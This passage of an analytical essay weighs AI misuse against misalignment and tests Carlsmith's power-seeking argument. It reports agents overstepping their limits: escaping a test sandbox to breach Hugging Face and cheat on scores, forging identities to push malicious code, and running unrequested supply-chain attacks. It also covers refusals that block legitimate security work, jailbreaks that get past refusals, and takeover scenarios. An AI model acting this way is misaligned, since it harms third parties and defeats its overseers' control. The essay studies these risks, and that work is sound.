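Now suppose that he wants money but no deaths, so he tells the agent to lock only the billing records. The agent locks the patient records too, because that makes the hospital more likely to pay. The attack he ordered is still misuse. The extra harm is misalignment by his standards as well as the developer's and society's. If he knew that agents often overreach, the extra harm is also misuse, because he chose to risk it. Like the disaster in Grace's essay, the extra harm required both a person's choice and a fault in the system.

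This second case is hypothetical, but Anthropic's incidents make it plausible. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name was similar to the fictional target's, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack, but a criminal would be giving it that instruction.

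### Attacks during legitimate work

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a hacking test without internet access. In each task, an agent had to exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed during the incident. The agents got onto the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions.

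Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check *how* they had found it, so they kept attacking for days, which didn't improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical".

OpenAI was both developer and user, so the developer's and user's intentions were the same, and the agents violated them. OpenAI describes the actions as misaligned and says that no human directed them. Yet it had unintentionally rewarded similar behavior in one training run that helped produce the main model involved, where agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat.

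Nobody seems to have acted out of malice. Hugging Face's chief executive said OpenAI had not, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as concluding that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI may have been careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. One team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the breach. OpenAI had also run the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers.

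If the people in charge had understood the danger and gone ahead anyway, the attack would count partly as misuse, because they would have knowingly risked it. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled an earlier security problem in July didn't realise how significant the signs were, which would make the attack a result of negligence. The category depends on what a few managers knew, even though the agents' actions and the damage would be the same either way.

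It can be even harder to tell what the user intended. In late July AISI ran a hacking test 122 times, and in 10 of them agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst one, an agent invented fake identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that they needed to be told. It would be odd to conclude from this that AISI's intentions were unclear, just as it would be odd to conclude that about an employer who hadn't told a new salesman not to forge signatures.

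AISI then studied similar behaviour in full simulation, where no real system was at risk. It gave models a hacking task and recorded how often they completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

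Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real user who wrote such a reply would share some responsibility for the attack, much like the people in the cheating experiments who turned a dial towards profit. But Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote its instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. The rewritten instructions left little doubt about what the user intended.

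AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and it warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Even so, the result suggests that resisting malicious users and behaving well without them are separate abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra carried out more unrequested attacks than Sol in AISI's tests.

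OpenAI's test of unrequested attacks gave the opposite result. OpenAI placed tempting targets around the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. An agent's restraint in one setting is evidently a weak predictor of its restraint in another.

### An agent that refuses its user

Suppose the extortionist's agent had refused because its developer trained it to. The agent would then be misaligned with the extortionist's intentions but aligned with the developer's, and the hospital would be safer because of the refusal.

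A developer's rules won't always serve society. A hospital's security engineer might ask the same agent to attack a copy of the hospital's own network so that she can fix its weaknesses. If the agent refuses, it follows the developer's rule, but neither she nor the hospital's patients benefit. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work of this kind at launch, and to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. In a worse example, a government might train a model to refuse to help citizens organise a lawful protest, and the model would be aligned with its developer when it refused.

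### Whose intention counts?

The table shows the result for each of the four cases. The third row is based on the Hugging Face attack, and the fourth assumes that the request really was harmful.

| What the agent does | Did the user intend it? | Did the developer intend it? | Does society want it? | Did a person intend or knowingly risk harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a criminal | Yes | No, unless the criminal altered the model | No | Yes |
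| Exceeds a criminal's orders | No | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks a third party during a legitimate task | No | No | No | No, by OpenAI's account |
| Refuses a criminal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the agent won't help |

An event can involve misuse, misalignment, both or neither, because misuse depends on whether a person meant harm or knowingly risked it, while misalignment depends on whether the agent departed from someone's intentions. For example, an agent that exceeds a criminal's orders and one that attacks Hugging Face during a test violate the intentions of the same kinds of people. The two cases differ only in whether a person meant harm or knowingly risked it.

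Engineers trying to contain an attack usually don't need these answers, so Ngo is right about their work. But a prosecutor has to know what the user intended, and a developer deciding whether to retrain a model has to know whether it did what the developer intended. A legislator deciding what developers may build has to start from what society wants, which people will dispute.

Anyone making an argument about existential risk also has to choose a standard for misalignment. If Carlsmith had judged AI systems by what society wants, a tyrant's obedient agents would count as misaligned, but so would many systems that work just as their makers planned.

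## Do misuse risks fit the six premises, or need their own argument?

Carlsmith judges an AI system by what its designers intended, so his six premises leave out much of what malicious people could do with agents. The table below shows whether each premise fits scaled misuse, in which many people delegate harm to agents or one person runs many operations at once. The short names in the left-hand column come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique of Carlsmith's argument.

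| Premise | Does scaled misuse satisfy it as written? | What a misuse version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Yes, though misuse can start with weaker systems | A lower bar |
| Incentives | Yes | An extra claim that malicious people can get the systems |
| Alignment Difficulty | No, and misuse may be easier if alignment is easy | A claim about how hard it is to make systems refuse malicious people |
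| Power-Seeking | No, because somebody intends the harm | Intended as well as unintended harm, and destruction as well as power |
| Disempowerment | No, though a takeover by people would have a similar result | Control by people, and mass killing without control |
| Catastrophe | Yes if everyone dies; less clearly if a few people rule | A new probability |

### Capable systems, and reasons to build them

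The Possibility premise is about APS systems, which plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. A misuse argument doesn't need one machine to have all these abilities, because a person can supply whatever the machine lacks. The Cairn operator knew why an online shop's payment system was worth reaching, and the agents only had to find a way in. In a larger plot, a person could decide whom to bribe, when to hide and when to attack.

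Misuse could therefore become dangerous before APS systems exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that people might develop many of the most dangerous capabilities before AI is advanced enough to transform society. But a plot that depends on a human strategist can grow only as fast as that person can make decisions. The agents of 2026 are also nowhere near capable of ending civilisation, even if someone instructed them to.

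The Incentives premise applies to misuse with little change. In Carlsmith's broad sense of "incentives", if people want tables and builders can make only flammable ones, builders have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would prefer safer ones. Companies have strong reasons to build agents that can find flaws in software, because honest customers will pay for them, and an agent that can find a flaw can often exploit it. The premise doesn't cover who gets to use the agents, so a misuse argument has to add a step about access.

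### If alignment turns out to be easy

The Alignment Difficulty premise separates misuse risk from misalignment risk. Carlsmith gives 52% to the first two premises together and 40% to this one given those two. That leaves 0.52 × 0.60, or about 31%, for futures in which people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to do so, and don't find it much harder to build ones that won't seek power against their wishes. These futures add nothing to his 5% estimate, but they are where a malicious person could most easily get a powerful agent that does what he wants.

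Someone who misuses an AI agent may not need it to be closely aligned with their goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* distinguishes static alignment, in which a system's goals match a person's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as the person's goals change. Someone who hopes to rule a country for decades needs dynamic alignment, but static alignment may be enough for a single attack if it lasts until the weapon is ready. Agents could therefore be reliable enough for a terrorist to use even if they are too unreliable for their makers' long-term purposes.

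A misuse version of this premise might say that capable systems that refuse malicious people will be much harder to build than ones that some malicious people can direct but that still look attractive to release. This claim has considerable support, since jailbreaks and retraining still get around refusals. Future developers may do better, but solving Carlsmith's problem would not by itself solve this one.

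### When somebody wants the harm

Misuse could easily do the $1 trillion of damage that the Power-Seeking premise requires. Carlsmith cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A deliberately released disease that did as much damage would do about 16 times what the premise requires, but it would not satisfy the premise, and neither would $1 trillion of fraud.

The reasons for believing the premise are different too. Carlsmith and others defend it by appealing to instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that this supports a much weaker conclusion than they need. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For a catastrophe to happen, an AI system would have to want power so much, or care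 so little about people, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He argues that the known examples of AI systems learning faulty goals, many from very simple systems, don't come close to showing that AI systems would go this far.

A misuse argument doesn't need instrumental convergence, because a person supplies both the goal and the indifference to the victims. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that models can recognise when a badly worded goal shouldn't be taken literally, although a chatbot's answer is a poor guide to what an agent will do. It offers no reassurance about a model whose owner has trained away its refusals. A reader could therefore accept Thorstad's whole case against the power-seeking argument and still worry about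 misuse.

### Ruling everyone, or killing them

According to the Disempowerment premise, unintended power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The result would be much the same if a small group used obedient agents to rule everyone else, and "nearly all" allows for the few who would keep power. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that anyone who thinks a misaligned system could disempower humanity should also think that people in control of an equally capable system could. This seems right about ability, since the obedient system would have the same skills and some human help.

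People disagree about how many would want to take control of humanity. Thorstad writes that very few people seek total and permanent control, partly because most find the prospect unappealing. *Misalignment or misuse?* says it is plausible that many people would take control if they could do so securely. Neither offers evidence about what people would do with a real opportunity. A takeover needs only one willing group, which is a reason for more concern, but that group would also have to control some of the most powerful AI systems in the world.

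Someone who releases a lethal disease might kill everyone without taking power. Carlsmith lists extinction among the ways a system might disempower humans, so you could count these deaths as disempowerment, but that alone doesn't make his 40% estimate apply. The estimate reflects a contest in which a system tries to gain ground while people respond with recalls, laws and better safeguards. Nobody can recall a disease once it has spread, although a disease, unlike such a system, can't plan ways around a quarantine.

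If everyone dies, the Catastrophe premise is almost automatically true. Permanent rule by a few people is harder to judge. Carlsmith's 95% estimate is for humans *unintentionally* losing power to AI systems, and he says he hasn't thought about it very much. Human rulers might preserve more of what people value than a misaligned system would, or they might be deliberately cruel, so their rule would need a separate estimate.

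To cover misuse as well, one can add a second argument alongside Carlsmith's, reword his premises, or build a new argument that starts from harmful groups of people and AI systems.

### Keeping the power-seeking argument narrow

Hadshar condenses the power-seeking argument into preconditions about what AI systems will be able to do, followed by claims about misalignment, power-seeking, and the consequences. A misuse argument can borrow most of the preconditions, but it has to replace the claims about misalignment and power-seeking with claims about people. Keeping the two arguments separate makes each easier to test, because Thorstad's objections then lower the probability of only the power-seeking argument, and new evidence about extremists affects only the misuse argument.

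Many writers already divide the subject this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses malicious use separately from malfunctions, which include loss of control. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats misuse as a danger that would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

The main drawback of using two arguments is that some disasters belong to both or to neither. In Grace's story of the business owner, the future is lost only because he both knowingly buys a dangerous system and gets one with the wrong values. Two people working separately might each count that disaster, or each leave it to the other. Hadshar also notes that some scholars think interactions between many AI systems could be another route to catastrophe, so even two complete arguments might not cover every risk.

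### Rewording the premises

Carlsmith himself hints at a broader version. He doubts that anyone can always draw a clear line between faulty objectives and other problems. If necessary, he writes, people could stop talking about alignment and focus on unintended behaviour, or simply on catastrophic behaviour "whatever its source". The last four premises might then become:

- It will be much harder to build capable systems that neither seek power by themselves nor help malicious people do great harm than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to release.
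- Some of these systems will cause more than $1 trillion of damage, whether or not anyone told them to.
- Some of this damage will grow until it kills nearly everyone or permanently deprives them of power.
- The result will be an existential catastrophe.

This version would produce one probability that powerful agents will destroy humanity's future for any reason, which many people want to know. It would count Grace's disaster exactly once and would also cover the 31% of futures in which alignment is fairly easy.

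But each reworded premise is true if either of two different things happens, so its probability can stay the same even when the chances of those two things change a lot. Suppose there is a 30% chance that agents do $1 trillion of damage by themselves and a 10% chance that people use them to do it. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%. Now suppose that better alignment cuts the first chance to 10%, while more obedient agents raise the second to 30%. The combined chance is still 37%, although developers have made one problem much smaller and governments face a much larger one. Deciding what to do would therefore require separate estimates for the two causes.

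### Arguing about coalitions instead

A new argument could start from Ngo's "misaligned coalitions", the single category he proposed for groups of people and AI systems. Its premises might be that such groups will form, that some will try to seize power illegitimately, that at least one of these will not be stopped, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe.

This approach works well when control passes gradually from people to machines. A dictator might begin by giving every order himself, then delegate more and more until he merely approves what his agents have already decided. At some point his regime's crimes might stop being misuse and become misalignment. Nobody could say exactly when, but the coalition and the danger to everyone outside it would be the same throughout.

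People have always formed coalitions to seize power, and none has ended humanity. A similar objection applies to AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, an outline by a research group that studies the future of AI. It argues that some superhuman systems will pursue goals, that those goals will probably be as bad for people as extinction, and that the systems will probably achieve them. Among its open questions, it notes that the same reasoning seems to apply to groups of people such as corporations, so its supporters need to explain why those aren't an existential risk.

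One explanation is that human groups depend on thousands of people who can refuse to cooperate, and face rivals with similar abilities. A group with loyal and very capable AI agents might have neither limitation. But anyone defending this explanation would have to show what the agents can do, who can get them and whether anyone can stop them, which are the steps of a separate misuse argument.

When estimating probabilities, it is better to give misuse its own argument, separate from the six premises, because the evidence for the two differs and progress on alignment can make one risk less likely and the other more likely.

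### A misuse argument, reconstructed

The argument below is reconstructed from the risk models and essays discussed so far, none of which contains it in quite this form. It uses Carlsmith's date of 2070 so that the results are comparable. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Probability that this and all earlier premises hold |
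|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable agents exist: they can do most of the work of an attack with worldwide effects. | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Malicious people can get them. | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Some of these people try to carry out such an attack. | 40% | 28.8% |
| 4. Safeguards fail to stop at least one of these attempts. | 70% | 20.2% |
| 5. Defence fails, and that attempt causes a worldwide disaster. | 50% | 10.1% |
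| 6. The harm is existential. | 20% | 2.0% |

The last two rows distinguish a global catastrophe from an existential one. On these numbers, humanity could recover from four out of five global catastrophes. Someone who thinks recovery is nearly always possible could accept the first five probabilities and still get a very small overall probability.

"Malicious" has to include people who knowingly risk the harm, or the third premise would cover almost nobody. A government that builds a devastating weapon as a deterrent and guards it badly could make the premise true without wanting anyone to die.

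Splitting the argument into six premises can distort the overall probability. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so extra premises tend to lower the product. Someone who gave each of these six premises 90% would get 53% overall, compared with 73% for a version with three premises at 90% each. Using fewer premises can distort the result in the other direction by hiding how many things have to go wrong.

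### Why one chain isn't enough

The table treats misuse as one sequence of events, but each malicious person goes through the last four steps separately. The premises therefore support the conclusion only if they are about the *same* attempt. Suppose a card thief gets past a model's safeguards, a cult tries to kill everyone, and a hospital's defences fail against a blackmailer. Each step has happened in some attempt, yet nobody has come close to a worldwide disaster. To rule out such cases, the fourth and fifth rows refer back to the attempts in the third.

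It is more accurate to separate the conditions that everyone shares from those that vary by attacker. Suppose there is a 50% chance that agents capable of such an attack exist and that an existential attack is physically possible at all. If so, 20 organised groups each have a one-in-1,000 chance of carrying one out by 2070, and 1,000 individuals each have a one-in-50,000 chance. These figures already include the chance that they try, the chance that they get past the safeguards, and so on. If the attackers succeed or fail independently, then:

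risk = 0.5 × [1 − 0.999²⁰ × 0.99998¹⁰⁰⁰] ≈ 2%

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one attacker succeeds. The total matches the table's, but this version also shows that the groups and the individuals contribute about equally to the risk, so identity checks that stopped every individual would cut the total to about 1%. That improvement would be hard to see in the single chain, because some people would still try and safeguards would still fail against at least one group, so the third and fourth premises might hardly change.

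The power-seeking argument also involves many actors, and Carlsmith notes that the harm from their separate systems can add up. But he points out that their results are linked, because if alignment is hard for one developer, it will probably be hard for the others. A single probability therefore describes this shared difficulty reasonably well.

No comparable fact links a cult, a blackmailer and a general, who differ in what they want, what they can afford and whom they fear. Even the formula with separate attackers omits the possibility that many attacks gradually weaken society, although none is existential alone.

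### Adding the two risks

Suppose the power-seeking argument gives a 5% risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 and the misuse argument gives 2%. The chance of at least one is the sum minus the overlap:

P(either) = P(power-seeking) + P(misuse) − P(both)

If the risks are independent, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. Subtracting this overlap from the 7% sum gives a total of 6.9%. Subtracting the chance of avoiding both from 1 gives the same answer: 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9%.

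Humanity can go extinct only once, so the 0.1% for "both" covers futures in which either danger would have been enough, even though only the first to arrive would have caused the extinction. Adding 5% and 2% would count those futures twice. The error is tiny here, but it grows with the risks. For example, two independent risks of 40% and 30% combine to 58%, while adding them gives 70%.

How the risks are related can matter more than the arithmetic:

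| Relation between the two risks | Overlap | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| No future counts towards both | 0% | 7% |
| Independent | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| Both require capable agents, which have a 50% chance of existing | 0.2% | 6.8% |
| The 5% already includes half of the misuse catastrophes | 1% | 6% |
| The 5% already includes all of them | 2% | 5% |

In the third row, neither catastrophe can happen without capable agents. If the agents exist, the risks are 10% and 4%, which combine to 13.6%. Averaging the cases with and without agents gives 6.8%, close to the independent result. But because both risks depend on the agents, the combined estimate should double to 13.6% once the agents exist.

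The last two rows show what happens when two estimates cover some of the same events. Carlsmith would count the power-seeking in Grace's story as unintended, so that disaster could already be part of the 5%. To avoid counting it twice, an analyst could assign every catastrophe in which systems escape human control to the power-seeking argument, and count as misuse only those that the agents' obedience was enough to cause. No catastrophe would then count towards both estimates, so they could simply be added.

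None of these totals is an estimate of the overall risk from AI, because the 2% is invented and Carlsmith has replaced his 5% with a figure above 10%. Risks of exactly 10% and 2% would combine to 11.8% if they were independent.

### When one risk changes the other

Misuse could release a misaligned system. A thief might steal a model that its developer had decided was too dangerous to deploy, and use it to commit fraud. If the model then escapes the thief's control and seizes power for itself, misuse will have led to a misalignment catastrophe.

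Both arguments could leave out that catastrophe. Carlsmith's third premise seems to require that the developer find the system attractive to deploy, which this developer didn't, and the thief never attempted anything with worldwide effects. Carlsmith does acknowledge that a system might get out into the world unintentionally. An analyst using two arguments would have to add this case explicitly to one of them.

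A misuse disaster that humanity survived could also affect what happened next. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well until other systems had disrupted civilisation enough to make seizing power worthwhile. A human attack could create the same opportunity. If there is a 10% chance of such an attack, and it would double the risk from misaligned systems from 5% to 10%, that risk becomes:

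0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%

The attack might instead frighten governments into controlling AI much more strictly. If that halved the later risk to 2.5%, the average would fall to 4.75%. Nobody knows which reaction is more likely.

Precautions against misalignment can also increase the risk of misuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that attempts to prevent misaligned AI could create tools for surveillance and control that a government could misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* mentions that alignment methods that work well but not reliably might make people less careful about misuse by giving a false impression of safety.

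The tradeoff between obedience and misuse makes it especially easy to combine the wrong numbers. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard:

| | Risk from misaligned systems | Risk from misuse | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 1% | 3% | 4.0% |
| Alignment is hard | 9% | 1% | 9.9% |
| Average | 5% | 2% | 6.9% |

A pessimist about alignment might combine one specialist's 9% with the 3% from another, who assumes that agents will do as they are told. The resulting 11.7% is too high whether agents turn out to be hard to align or reliably obedient, because combining the estimates assumes they are both.
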